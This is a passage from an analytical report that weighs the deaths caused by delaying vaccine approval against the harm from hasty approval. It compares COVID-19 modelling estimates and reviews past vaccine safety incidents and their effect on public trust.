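The estimate of American lives saved by having vaccines 90 days earlier falls from 130,000 to 65,000 when the count runs to January 2022. In the model, people vaccinated in September have lost much of their protection by the following autumn, and fewer of them have immunity from infection. More of them therefore die in the next wave than in the real epidemic, which cancels part of the earlier gain.

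The size of this rebound is very uncertain. The modellers compared the runs in which vaccine protection lasted longest with those in which it was shortest, a difference of only 14 days. With vaccination starting 30 days earlier, one group had about 32,000 fewer American deaths by January 2022, and the other had about 11,000 more. The modellers could not say with confidence whether earlier vaccination would have saved American lives by that date, although their estimates of lives saved by July were all positive.

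The difference between the countries remained when the modellers raised American booster coverage to the British level in their model. By January 2022, about half of Britons had received a booster, compared with only about a quarter of Americans.

The July figures are better evidence of what a delay did in the first winter, but they shouldn't be read as the number of people who would be alive today. A death in the second winter counts as much as one in the first, and stopping in July leaves those later deaths out. Still, somebody who dies in December 2021 instead of January 2021 has gained most of a year. Health services that started vaccinating sooner could also have offered boosters sooner, which would have reduced the rebound.

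### What the model assumes about doses and behaviour

The modellers estimated supply by spreading Pfizer's and Moderna's 2020 output, about 70 million doses, over the year. They assumed production rose steadily until the end of July, stayed level until just before authorization and then rose again. They also assumed the first country to approve a vaccine would get nearly all the doses.

These assumptions imply that by mid-November the two companies had made about 30 million doses, roughly 20 million of them Pfizer's, though its chief executive had expected only a few million that month. The modellers call their approach cautious because earlier approval would have given companies a reason to expand production sooner. It may be cautious about the year's total, but it seems to overstate how many doses were ready in the autumn. The American estimates are therefore probably too high, especially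 for 90 days.

The paper also adds the two countries' estimates together to get 63,000 to 180,000 lives. But each estimate is calculated as if that country could use nearly the whole world's supply, so the total counts some doses twice.

Demand is less of a problem. Ninety days before authorization, 39% of Americans surveyed said they intended to get a vaccine, compared with 41% at authorization. In Britain the figures were 71% and 73%. People might have been warier of a vaccine that had arrived in September, but when the modellers cut demand by 10%, the estimated range of American lives saved fell only to 40,000 to 120,000.

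Changes in behaviour are harder to account for. The model assumes social contact would have stayed the same, even though earlier vaccination would have led governments to lift restrictions and people to go out more. Some of the benefit would then have been a more normal life rather than fewer deaths.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, studied the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new disease. For COVID-19, that would have meant starting vaccination on 20 April 2020, 232 days before it actually began. They estimated that, with restrictions unchanged, this would have averted 8.33 million deaths worldwide by the end of 2021, including 1.33 million in high-income countries. If governments had lifted restrictions as vaccination progressed, they estimated that it would have averted 5.76 million deaths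 worldwide, but countries would have had a combined 12,600 fewer days of restrictions.

Faster regulators could have produced very little of that 232-day gain, because no large trials had begun by April and mass production was still months away.

The American and British model also assumes that the earlier vaccine would have been as safe and effective as the real one, which leaves out any harm from the shortcuts needed to save time. Its results therefore estimate only the delay cost, one of the four numbers in the break-even formula, and aren't enough by themselves to show that regulators should have moved faster.

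The modellers offer a rough case for investing in speed. They suppose a vaccine has a 33% chance of success and that some improvement in testing has a 6% chance of bringing it forward by 30 days, a 3% chance of 60 days and a 1% chance of 90 days. On average this would save 3,300 lives in the two countries. They put the cost at $100 million, or "about 300 USD per life saved", but $100 million divided by 3,300 is about $30,000. That is still very cheap by the standards of health spending, but the 6%, 3% and 1% chances are invented for the example.

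### Two simpler reconstructions

Another analysis estimates the effect of earlier American approval in two ways. The first method moves the vaccination record earlier and reduces each week's actual deaths according to how many more people would have had two doses. It relies on official data in which unvaccinated people were on average 16.6 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as vaccinated people. By this method, approval in mid-November would have saved 17,000 lives, and approval in August would have saved 130,000.

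The analysis treats these estimates as lower limits because they ignore transmission. They are also low because the method assumes that the first people vaccinated were at average risk. Those people included nursing-home residents and other people over 75, so two per cent of the population can account for far more than two per cent of the deaths.

The second method uses an epidemic model by the economist Andrew Atkeson, in which people become more careful as deaths rise and relax as they fall. With this method, the estimate is 112,000 lives saved for a mid-November start and 350,000 for an August start. The first few weeks of acceleration save the most lives because they slow the winter wave before it peaks. Starting 28 days earlier, in mid-November, saves an average of 4,000 lives per day of acceleration, more than the number of Americans dying each day in early December.

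A one-day delay can lead to more deaths than occur in one day if earlier vaccination would have broken chains of infection. But the model moves vaccination forward without accounting for whether the doses existed. In November, doses would have gone to a few million people at most, many of them in nursing homes, where they would have prevented many deaths but done little to slow the spread elsewhere. The figure of 112,000 therefore looks too high.

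The economists Bjoerkheim and Tabarrok calculated that offering the vaccine to nursing home residents three months earlier would have saved 40,000 American lives, or one for every 35 of the about 1.4 million residents. Their calculation doesn't include transmission, but transmission matters less when the aim is to protect a small group at very high risk. But three months earlier would have been mid-September, when Pfizer had no efficacy result and few doses.

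### Forecasts of what challenge trials would gain

The estimates discussed so far use the known course of the epidemic. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) had to predict it in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*. They used data up to mid-June 2020 to compare ways of testing a vaccine, assuming that trials would begin on 1 August.

In Berry and colleagues' traditional trial, 30,000 people receive two doses and researchers then follow them for 180 days. In the adaptive version, researchers check the results every 30 days and can stop early if the vaccine is working. The challenge trial needs only 250 volunteers and 14 days of observation after infection, but researchers first have to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose. Experts disagreed about how long that would take, so Berry and colleagues tried times from 30 to 120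 days. A safety study of 5,000 people would follow while the company applied for approval.

They ran 756 combinations of assumptions. In the one they discuss most, the vaccine is 50% effective, people become more cautious when deaths rise, and 10 million Americans a day can be vaccinated after approval:

| Trial design | Days from start to approval | US deaths averted by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
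| Traditional | 476 | 3,000 |
| Adaptive | about 250 | 26,000 |
| Challenge, 30 days to prepare | 221 | 34,000 |
| Challenge, 60 days to prepare | 251 | 25,000 |
| Challenge, 90 days to prepare | 281 | 18,000 |

The fastest challenge trial saves about 8,000 more lives than the adaptive trial. That advantage disappears if preparation takes 60 days, and at 90 days the challenge trial saves about 8,000 fewer lives. About a month of laboratory work therefore determines which design saves more lives. Letting the adaptive trial stop early saves 23,000 more lives than the traditional design, which is far more than a challenge trial adds, and doesn't require deliberately infecting anyone.

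The forecast depends even more on how the epidemic develops. If the restrictions of June 2020 had stayed in place until the virus died out, the fastest challenge trial would have saved about 1,200 lives and the adaptive trial 250. If the country had reopened under close monitoring, the challenge trial would have saved 75,000 and the adaptive trial 59,000. Challenge trials have the greatest relative advantage when the virus is rare, because it then takes a long time for enough volunteers in an ordinary trial to fall ill.

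The ordinary trials finished much faster than Berry and colleagues expected. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine 137 days after its large trial began. Berry and colleagues had allowed 120 days for the application and review alone, which actually took 32 days. The trial produced a clear result quickly because infections surged in the autumn and the vaccine was about 95% effective, rather than the 50% that Berry and colleagues had assumed. Even their fastest challenge trial would have led to approval in March 2021, three months after Pfizer's vaccine was authorized.

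The paper's challenge trial would have taken 101 days, including 30 days of preparation, to show whether the vaccine worked. Pfizer's ordinary trial took 105 days. The estimate of 8,000 lives therefore applies to a hypothetical epidemic and approval process. The paper still gives a good reason to prepare strains and clinics before the next pandemic, in which the virus may spread more slowly.

### The economic cost

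Counting only deaths leaves out lost work and schooling. Casey Mulligan tried to include these losses in the working paper *Peltzman Revisited* (2021). He estimated the cost of a six-month delay in the United States in two ways, and readers can scale his results for longer or shorter delays.

The first method puts a dollar value on the deaths. COVID-19 was killing about 500,000 Americans a year, and Mulligan assumed that a vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths, or 225,000 in six months. He valued each at $2.1 million, rather than the roughly $10 million economists commonly use for an American life, because the people who died of COVID-19 had, on average, about a fifth as many healthy years left as the general population. The total is $0.47 trillion.

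Mulligan's second method adds what people gave up to avoid infection. He had earlier estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity costs $4.3 trillion over six months and cuts private production by about 25%. If a vaccine's arrival raises production by 3%, it recovers about an eighth of that cost, or $0.51 trillion; a 10% rise recovers $1.7 trillion. He then adds the value of the deaths averted, which are fewer under this method because people with a vaccine go out more. The totals range from $0.68 trillion to $2.05 trillion.

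In theory, the two methods should roughly agree. If people take precautions up to the point where one more isn't worth the trouble, the lives saved with behaviour held constant already measure most of the vaccine's value. Mulligan suggests the methods disagree either because he has some numbers wrong or because people and governments took more precautions than a value of $2.1 million per life would justify. He thinks school closures are a clear example of such excessive precautions.

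Mulligan assumes that the effect of a vaccine on production is 3, 5 or 10%, rather than measuring it, and that choice accounts for most of the range in his totals. Scaled down to three weeks, the totals are between $54 billion and $240 billion. Even the low end is far more than the FDA would have needed to spend on extra reviewers. But this scaling, like the simple multiplication, assumes that the whole recovery would have started three weeks earlier.

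### Boosters in 2021

The following summer, the FDA faced a similar choice about a third dose of a vaccine that millions of people had already taken. Protection was fading, and Israel, which had vaccinated early, saw a new wave of serious illness among vaccinated people. Israel authorized a third dose in late July 2021. The United States followed almost two months later, at first mainly for people over 65 or in poor health.

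Harris (2023), in *New study suggests more US lives could have been saved*, reports an estimate by the law and finance scholar Bernard Black and colleagues. They combined Israeli and American vaccination records with data from Milwaukee County, where they could match individual deaths to vaccinations. They estimated that 29,000 more vaccinated Americans would have survived to the end of June 2022 if the United States had matched Israel on boosters. The boosters Americans did receive saved an estimated 41,000 lives.

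Earlier authorization alone would have saved fewer than 29,000 people, because that figure also assumes that Americans would have received boosters as widely and as quickly as Israelis did. Many older Americans never had a booster even after the FDA allowed it, which Black blames on muddled public advice.

Waiting offered less benefit than in 2020 because Israel was already giving the same dose to the same age groups and sharing its results. The FDA also wanted American data, but Black points out that these data did not exist yet, since Americans had been vaccinated later and their protection had had less time to fade.

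### How many lives the vaccines saved overall

Estimates of how many lives earlier vaccines would have saved seem to depend on how many lives the vaccines saved in total, and researchers disagree widely about that. Using recorded COVID-19 deaths, Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries in the first year of vaccination. They estimated 19.8 million using excess deaths, which capture more of the toll in poorer countries.

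John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues estimated a much lower number, 2.5 million, for a period almost four times as long. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* gives their range as 1.4 to 4.0 million. They divided the world's population into groups by age and other characteristics, then multiplied the number of people in each group by the share who would have caught the virus, the infection's fatality rate and the vaccine's effectiveness. About 90% of the lives saved were among people aged 60 and over. EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* also emphasises the benefit to this age group.

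Watson and colleagues assume that without vaccines people would have mixed just as they did with them, which produces 31.4 million deaths in a single year. With so many deaths, people would surely have stayed at home and governments would have reimposed closures, so the estimate of deaths prevented is probably too high. They say they made no adjustment for this because nobody can predict the response. Counting the protection of unvaccinated people explains little of the gap, since direct protection accounts for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths they estimate were prevented.

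Two studies compared places that vaccinated at different speeds instead of simulating an epidemic. *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality* (Agrawal, Sood and Whaley, 2023) compared countries that vaccinated at different times and found that vaccination averted 2.4 million excess deaths across 141 countries. *Vaccinations Against COVID-19 May Have Averted Up To 140,000 Deaths* (Gupta, Cantor and colleagues, 2021) compared American states over the first five months of vaccination. These comparisons don't require guessing what would have happened without vaccines, but they can be wrong if places that vaccinated quickly also differed in other ways, such as wealth or health care.

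The estimate of total deaths prevented matters most in rough calculations that apply it directly. About 190,000 people died of COVID-19 in the United States and Britain in the last three months of 2020. By Watson and colleagues' lower estimate, vaccines prevented 79% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in their first year. Applying that share to the 190,000 gives 150,000 avoidable deaths. If vaccines instead prevented 2.5 million deaths, as Ioannidis estimates, the share would be at most about 42%, because at least 3.5 million people died of COVID-19 after vaccination began. The same calculation then gives at most about 80,000 avoidable deaths.

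This dispute has less effect on models of a short delay. Such a model starts from recorded deaths and estimates how many of those people would have been vaccinated in time. It depends on how well the vaccine prevented death in early 2021, when the evidence for this was good, but not on how many people would have died without any vaccine. Someone who accepts Ioannidis's total should still expect that an earlier start would have saved many American lives that winter.

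### The estimates compared

The most useful single estimate for starting vaccination about a month earlier is the American and British model's 53,000 lives saved, because the model includes age, waves of infection and waning immunity. At the same rate, starting three weeks earlier would have saved about 37,000 American lives by July 2021. The true number is lower because doses were short in November, but nobody has calculated how much lower. The table shows lives saved unless marked otherwise.

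| Estimate | Delay assumed | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, Marginal Revolution | 30 days | Daily deaths times days | 60,000 (US) | Assumes a constant death toll and no shortage of doses |
| Jones, quoted by Marginal Revolution | A few weeks | None given | At least 100,000 (US) | Equals 38 days of deaths at the December rate |
| US and UK model, to July 2021 | 30 to 90 days | Epidemic model fitted to recorded deaths | 53,000 to 130,000 (US), 10,000 to 48,000 (UK) | Assumes more doses in autumn than Pfizer expected |
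| Same model, to January 2022 | 30 to 90 days | Same | 45,000 to 65,000 (US), 8,000 to 65,000 (UK) | Very sensitive to how long protection lasts |
| Scaled-down death toll | Approval in mid-November or August | Real deaths reduced by extra vaccination | 17,000 or 130,000 (US) | Treats the first people vaccinated as average |
| Atkeson's model | Approval in mid-November or August | Epidemic model with changing behaviour | 112,000 or 350,000 (US) | No limit on doses |
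| Bjoerkheim and Tabarrok | Three months, nursing homes only | Calculation without transmission | 40,000 (US) | No efficacy result that early |
| Berry and colleagues | About one month, adaptive against challenge trial | Forecast from June 2020 | 8,000 (US) | Expected approval in March 2021 at the earliest |
| Mulligan | Six months | Value of deaths, with or without lost activity | $0.47 trillion, or $0.68 to $2.05 trillion (US) | Assumes the vaccine's effect on production |
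| Barnsley and colleagues | 232 days | Epidemic model fitted to excess deaths | 5.76 to 8.33 million (world) | Needs a vaccine ready within 100 days |
| Black and colleagues, reported by Harris | About two months, for boosters | Comparison with Israel | 29,000 (US) | Combines late approval with low uptake |

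## Cases of harm from hasty approval, and their effect on public trust

Approving a vaccine sooner saves people who would die because of a delay, but it also risks H, the deaths that a harmful product would cause in general use. The worked examples use an invented figure for H of 2,000 deaths among 20 million recipients, or 1 in 10,000. Several real vaccines have harmed people because of honest mistakes, and their records show how large H has been and whether a longer wait would have revealed the harm.

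### The Cutter polio vaccine, 1955

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that the vaccine had worked in a large field trial, and the US government licensed six manufacturers the same day. Some vaccine from one of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, still contained live virus.

The harm came to light within two weeks. According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), officials heard on 25 April about a child in Chicago who had become paralysed a week after receiving Cutter's vaccine. Five more cases in California followed the next day, and on 27 April Cutter recalled everything it had shipped. Chance was an unlikely explanation, because investigators found 35 cases of polio among first- and second-grade children who had received Cutter's vaccine, where they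 expected 5, and the paralysis usually began in the injected limb.

By October, Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*, had counted 204 polio cases from about 405,000 injections. The disease paralysed 158 of these people and killed 11. Of the 158, 61 had received the vaccine and 97 were relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children, so counting only vaccine recipients would have missed most of the paralysis. Later totals differ a little. *Deaths following vaccination* (Miller, Moro and colleagues) gives 164 cases of paralysis and 10 deaths, and CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* attributes more than 250 cases of polio to Cutter.

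Following the trial's volunteers for longer would not have revealed the problem with Cutter's vaccine, because the trial used vaccine from two other companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. The fault also lay in particular production lots. Two of Cutter's lots, which supplied about 124,000 injections, account for 51 of the 79 polio cases among recipients in Nathanson and Hall's figures. Another lot supplied 34,000 injections and was linked to no cases.

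A closer look at manufacturing would probably have exposed the problem. The federal laboratory responsible for vaccines completed its own tissue-culture tests on only about half the lots before releasing them. It asked manufacturers for records of the lots they wanted to sell, but not the lots they had thrown away. The Public Health Service found afterwards that live virus had often survived past the point when the process should have killed it. There had been a warning a year earlier, when two of the first six experimental lots failed the government's safety tests. The charity in charge of the field trial then required manufacturers to produce 11 successive lots without live virus, according to City Journal's *Why new vaccines are scarce*, but the federal laboratory did not require this.

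A few more weeks before licensing could therefore have given officials a high chance of detecting a problem or almost none, depending on whether they spent the time on the factories or on the trial.

### The swine flu campaign, 1976

In February 1976 a flu virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and the government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the campaign reached 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Sencer, the CDC director who had recommended the campaign, lost his job over it.

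Some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 cases over four months, 532 of them in people who had recently had the vaccine. It estimates that the vaccine caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or a little over 400 cases in total. Miller and colleagues put the deaths at 53, but they also say that about 5% of people with the syndrome die, which would imply only about 20 deaths among those 400 cases.

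Health officials had set up a system to monitor side effects alongside the campaign. When cases began to appear, four states investigated theirs in detail and reported the data to the CDC, which compared the rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December because of these preliminary results, according to a CDC surveillance report.

No realistic trial would have found this harm. By the rule of three, researchers would have had to vaccinate 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A single case would not have shown that the vaccine was the cause, because the syndrome also occurs in unvaccinated people. Sencer and Millar conclude that only mass use reveals such side effects.

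Waiting would still have prevented the harm, but for a different reason. D was zero because there was no pandemic, and another few months of watching the virus would have made that clearer. One member of the government's advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine and not give it yet. Officials reasonably feared that once the virus began to spread, it would move faster than they could vaccinate. But with a stockpile, only the injections would have remained to be done, and the campaign gave 45 million in ten weeks.

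### Dengvaxia in the Philippines, 2016 and 2017

Dengue is a mosquito-borne disease with four types, and a second infection is usually more dangerous than the first. Dengvaxia, made by Sanofi Pasteur, was the first licensed dengue vaccine. According to *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery*, the Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren in April 2016. More than 830,000 had received at least one dose by the time the government stopped in November 2017.

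In a child who has never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, so the child's first real infection can be as severe as a second. Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, assume that 15% of the Filipino recipients, about 125,000 children, had never had dengue. WHO's *Q&A on dengue vaccine* gives their risk of severe dengue over five years as about 4 in 1,000, compared with 1.7 in 1,000 without the vaccine. That comes to about 290 extra severe cases.

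Another calculation gives almost the same answer. *Identification of prior dengue-naïve Dengvaxia recipients with an increased risk* cites an estimate of 1,077 severe cases among all recipients over four years. Flasche and colleagues calculate that the vaccine caused 28% of such cases over a five-year period. If the same share applies to the four-year estimate, the vaccine caused about 300 of those cases.

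Yet the vaccine protected the other 85% of recipients well. Flasche and colleagues estimate that it prevented ten severe cases for each one it caused, and reduced severe dengue among the vaccinated children by about 70% overall, so H was negative as a net figure. The ratio is lower where fewer children have had dengue. Infection Control Today reports that the World Health Organization's revised advice puts it at only four to one in areas where 70% have had the disease.

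The number of children the vaccine killed is uncertain because nobody died of dengue in the trials. WHO (2018) puts the death rate among hospitalised patients at 0.1% to 1%, which suggests between one and seven deaths among the roughly 670 extra hospitalisations. According to DW, a Philippine expert panel examined 14 deaths and thought three might be connected with the vaccine. The Inquirer's *Dengvaxia may have caused deaths of 15 children* describes a later review of 62 cases, which found 15 deaths with a possible link but only one consistent with the vaccine as the cause. These 15 children died within six months of vaccination, but the extra risk begins about 30 months after the first dose, so the vaccine more likely failed to protect most of them than caused their deaths.

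Waiting longer could have revealed this harm, but only if the wait had been very long and researchers had known which volunteers had already had dengue. *Dengue Vaccine*, the 2021 recommendations of a US advisory committee, reports that the risk to never-infected children was lowest in the first two years and peaked in the third. The main efficacy results covered 25 months. Researchers had taken blood before vaccination from only some of the volunteers, so they did not know who had already been infected. Sanofi worked this out in 2017, using a new laboratory test on samples from after the third dose.

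Regulators had a warning from the Asian trial, in which vaccinated children aged two to five were 7.45 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to go to hospital with severe dengue (Jamrozik, Heriot and colleagues 2021, *Vaccine-enhanced disease*). Nobody knew whether the cause was their age or their lack of earlier infections. Regulators licensed the vaccine for children of nine and over, which would have solved the problem only if age was the cause. In 2016 outside researchers recommended limiting it to people who had already had dengue, "regardless of inconvenience or cost". This limit would have preserved most of the benefit, but there was no cheap and reliable way to test hundreds of thousands of children for past infection.

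A Philippine health official told DW that the vaccine needed three to five more years of monitoring. By Flasche and colleagues' figures, withholding it from everyone for that long would have led to many more severe cases than it prevented.

### Blood clots and the pauses of 2021

The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccines caused a rare and often fatal combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. Norwegian doctors reported five cases and three deaths among about 130,000 recipients of the AstraZeneca vaccine, many of them young health workers. Britain gave the vaccine to about 25 million people and recorded around 80 deaths, or roughly 1 in 300,000. By March 2022, the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths from the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, about one death for every two million doses.

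These risks were too small for the trials to establish. Johnson & Johnson's trial did include one case, in a 25-year-old man, and the company paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate. With a single case, investigators couldn't rule out coincidence.

Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March. Three days later the European Medicines Agency concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccinations with it the next day, but Denmark never did. The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after six cases of rare blood clots in 6.8 million doses, and resumed ten days later.

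Faranda and colleagues (2021) simulated the suspension in France and Italy and estimated that it would lead to far more COVID-19 deaths than the clots would have caused, even on pessimistic assumptions about the clots.

A rough calculation gives a similar result for the American pause. Clinics had been giving about 160,000 Johnson & Johnson doses a day, so the ten-day pause postponed about 1.6 million. Roughly 700 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, mostly among the roughly 200 million who had not yet had a vaccine, or about 3.5 deaths per million unvaccinated people per day. If 1.6 million people waited ten days longer, about 56 of them would have died of COVID-19. The same doses would have caused about one death from clots. The 56 is an upper limit, since many people could get a different vaccine.

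The pause gave officials time to warn doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, the usual drug, because it could make them worse. But they could have issued that warning without stopping vaccination. Britain never paused the vaccine, but in April it began offering people under 30 a different one, and in May it extended this to people under 40. Younger people faced a higher risk of clots and a lower risk from COVID-19, so the vaccine made least sense for them.

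### Whether caution keeps people willing

Defenders of such pauses often argue that people agree to have a vaccine because they trust the regulator to stop a dangerous one. On this view, a regulator that hurries or ignores warnings may lose more lives through refusals than it saves through speed.

Suppose vaccination lowers a person's chance of dying of COVID-19 over the following year by 1 in 1,000. The Johnson & Johnson pause would then have offset the deaths it caused if it persuaded 56,000 people who would otherwise have refused a vaccine to get one, or about 0.03% of the Americans who were still unvaccinated. If it instead frightened off 56,000 more people, it would have done twice the harm. The three-week delay in authorizing Pfizer's vaccine is much harder to justify in this way. If it led to 37,000 deaths, the high estimate that ignores the shortage of doses, it would have had to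 persuade 37 million people to offset them, or about one American adult in seven.

In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. In the September survey, 78% were more concerned that approval would move too fast than too slowly. But surveys of general worries don't measure how much a particular decision changes what people do.

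Kreps and colleagues tested this with an experiment in July 2020. They showed about 2,000 American adults pairs of imaginary vaccines with randomly varied features, and asked which they would choose. The effects on the probability of choosing a vaccine were:

| Change in the vaccine | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Emergency authorization instead of full approval | −3 |
| Efficacy of 90% instead of 50% | +16 |
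| Serious side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 |
| Developed in China instead of the United States | −13 |

The route to approval mattered much less than how well the vaccine worked. But the experiment may understate the importance of the route, because participants read the exact rate of side effects. In real life, people have to rely on the approval process to discover that rate.

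If waiting three weeks had raised willingness by the same 3 percentage points, about 8 million more adults would have had the vaccine. If vaccination lowered each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, that would have saved about 8,000 lives, far fewer than the 37,000 the delay would have lost. The delay would have saved as many lives as it lost only if vaccination lowered each person's risk by nearly 5 in 1,000. That is plausible for older people, but most of them wanted the vaccine anyway.

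Suspicion about the motives for an approval may damage public trust more than the speed of the approval does. Bokemper and colleagues found that Americans had less confidence in a vaccine approved a week before the November 2020 election than in one approved a week after it. This finding is a better defence of the FDA's two-month follow-up rule than the general argument for caution, because the rule made approval before the election almost impossible.

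In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in 2020, Petersen and colleagues found that frankly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated.

The evidence from the 2021 pauses in AstraZeneca vaccination does not strongly support either side. YouGov found that the share of people who thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe rose to 55% in Germany and 61% in France, while confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up. Sønderskov and colleagues found that Danes remained as willing as before to have a COVID-19 vaccine. By September 2021, more than 80% of Danes over 12 had completed their vaccination, although Danes have unusually high trust in their authorities. A pause seems mainly to reduce trust in the vaccine concerned.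 Denmark could switch to other vaccines, but many poorer countries were relying on AstraZeneca's.

In the United States, vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million a day in the week of the Johnson & Johnson pause and fell by about a third over the following month. The number would have fallen soon even without the pause, because most people who were eager for a vaccine had received one by then, though some commentators blamed the pause for the decline.

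In June 2021, about three in ten unvaccinated adults told KFF, a health research organisation, that full approval would make them more likely to get a vaccine. After the Pfizer vaccine received full approval in August, first doses rose only briefly and were falling again in September. In a later KFF survey, about one in six recently vaccinated adults called the approval a major reason for their decision, while far more cited the Delta wave. Approval also made it easier for employers to require vaccination, and the Pentagon announced its requirement for troops within two days.

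Researchers don't yet seem to have asked people in 2025 or 2026 whether they would take a vaccine designed by AI. The nearest evidence is a Pew survey from June 2025, in which about two thirds of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, though supporting that role is not the same as agreeing to be injected. The experiment by Kreps and colleagues suggests that proven efficacy would reassure people, but that distrust of the developer could cancel out most of that benefit.

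### Sputnik V

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, before the phase 3 trial had begun. Researchers had tested it on 76 people. The vaccine seems to have worked, since the developers reported in February 2021 that it was 91.6% effective, but outside scientists found inconsistencies in the results and could not get the underlying data.

In a February 2021 survey by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62% of respondents were unwilling to have the Sputnik V vaccine and 30% were willing. Doses were free, and Moscow had begun mass vaccination in December 2020. By late October 2021, when the official death toll exceeded 1,000 a day, only about a third of Russia's population had completed a course of any vaccine.

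Early approval gained Russia very little time, because it began vaccinating the public in the same month as Britain and the United States. It is harder to say how much trust Russia lost, since many Russians already distrusted their government and health service and might have refused a vaccine that had gone through every trial. The case shows that early approval can be nearly worthless if doses are scarce and people don't want them, but it can't show that haste made people reluctant.

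### When distrust spreads to other vaccines

Before Dengvaxia, the Philippines was among the ten countries with the highest confidence in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Larson and colleagues found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018. Vaccination rates dropped, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. Measles killed more than 400 people in the first few months of 2019, many times the number Dengvaxia is likely to have killed. The Dengvaxia scare can't account for all of these deaths, because measles vaccination had already been declining for several years.

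Honest mistakes do not always damage public trust. According to Discover's *Why Americans Fear They're Playing Vaccine Roulette*, neither the Cutter vaccine nor the swine flu campaign shook Americans' confidence in science. In the Philippines, politicians and the media turned Dengvaxia into a national scandal, and parents could not easily find out whether their own children were at risk.

People in Pakistan had a better reason to distrust vaccination campaigns. In 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. The vaccine was real, but the team moved on before giving people in the first neighbourhood all their doses. The Guardian revealed the operation that July. The Pakistani Taliban then used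 it as evidence that vaccinators were spies and that vaccines were harmful.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022) measured the effect in *In Vaccines We Trust?* They compared children who were due for routine vaccines before and after the revelation of the CIA's campaign, in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. They expected parents in districts with more support to be more receptive to the Taliban's claims. Vaccination rates fell by a further 12% to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support. These vaccines, which protected against diseases such as polio and measles, were unrelated to the CIA's campaign.

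This comparison assumes that vaccination in the two kinds of district would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also can't separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda about it. It would miss any fall in vaccination that was equally large everywhere, so the total effect may have been greater. In 2012 the Taliban banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west, and gunmen began killing vaccinators. The White House promised in 2014 that the CIA would no longer use vaccination campaigns as cover.

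### The range of H

The table gives the direct deaths in each case per 20 million recipients, for comparison with the 2,000 deaths in the worked examples.

| Vaccine | Recipients | Deaths it caused | Deaths per 20 million recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine | 405,000 | 10 or 11, including contacts | About 500 |
| Swine flu vaccine | 45 million | About 20 to 53 | About 10 to 25 |
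| Dengvaxia, Philippines | 830,000 | Perhaps 1 to 7 | About 25 to 170, before subtracting deaths prevented |
| AstraZeneca, Britain | 25 million | About 80 | About 65 |
| AstraZeneca, Norway | 130,000 | 3 | About 460 |
| Johnson & Johnson, US | 19 million doses | 9 | About 10 |

In these cases H was between about 10 and 500, so 2,000 was a pessimistic assumption. If a delay causes 500 deaths, lowering H from 2,000 to 500 raises the break-even probability from 24% to 56%. If the delay causes 53,000 deaths, the break-even probability with H at 500 is over 99%.

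The table does not include paralysis from polio, which at Cutter's rate would have affected about 7,800 people for every 20 million injections. It also leaves out the deaths that followed a loss of trust in other vaccines, as in the Philippines.

The range also comes from vaccines that regulators allowed into general use, most after large trials, so it can't justify skipping such trials. Jamrozik and colleagues describe two vaccines that proved far more dangerous in trials. A vaccine against RSV led to the deaths of two toddlers in 1966. Decades later, among surgical patients who caught a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection, a vaccine against the bacterium raised the death rate from 4% to 26%. If regulators had approved either vaccine on early results, H could have been many times larger than any value in the table.

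The Pakistan case is the only one in which anyone set out to deceive the recipients, and even there the vaccine was genuine.

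## Economic models of applicants with aims of their own

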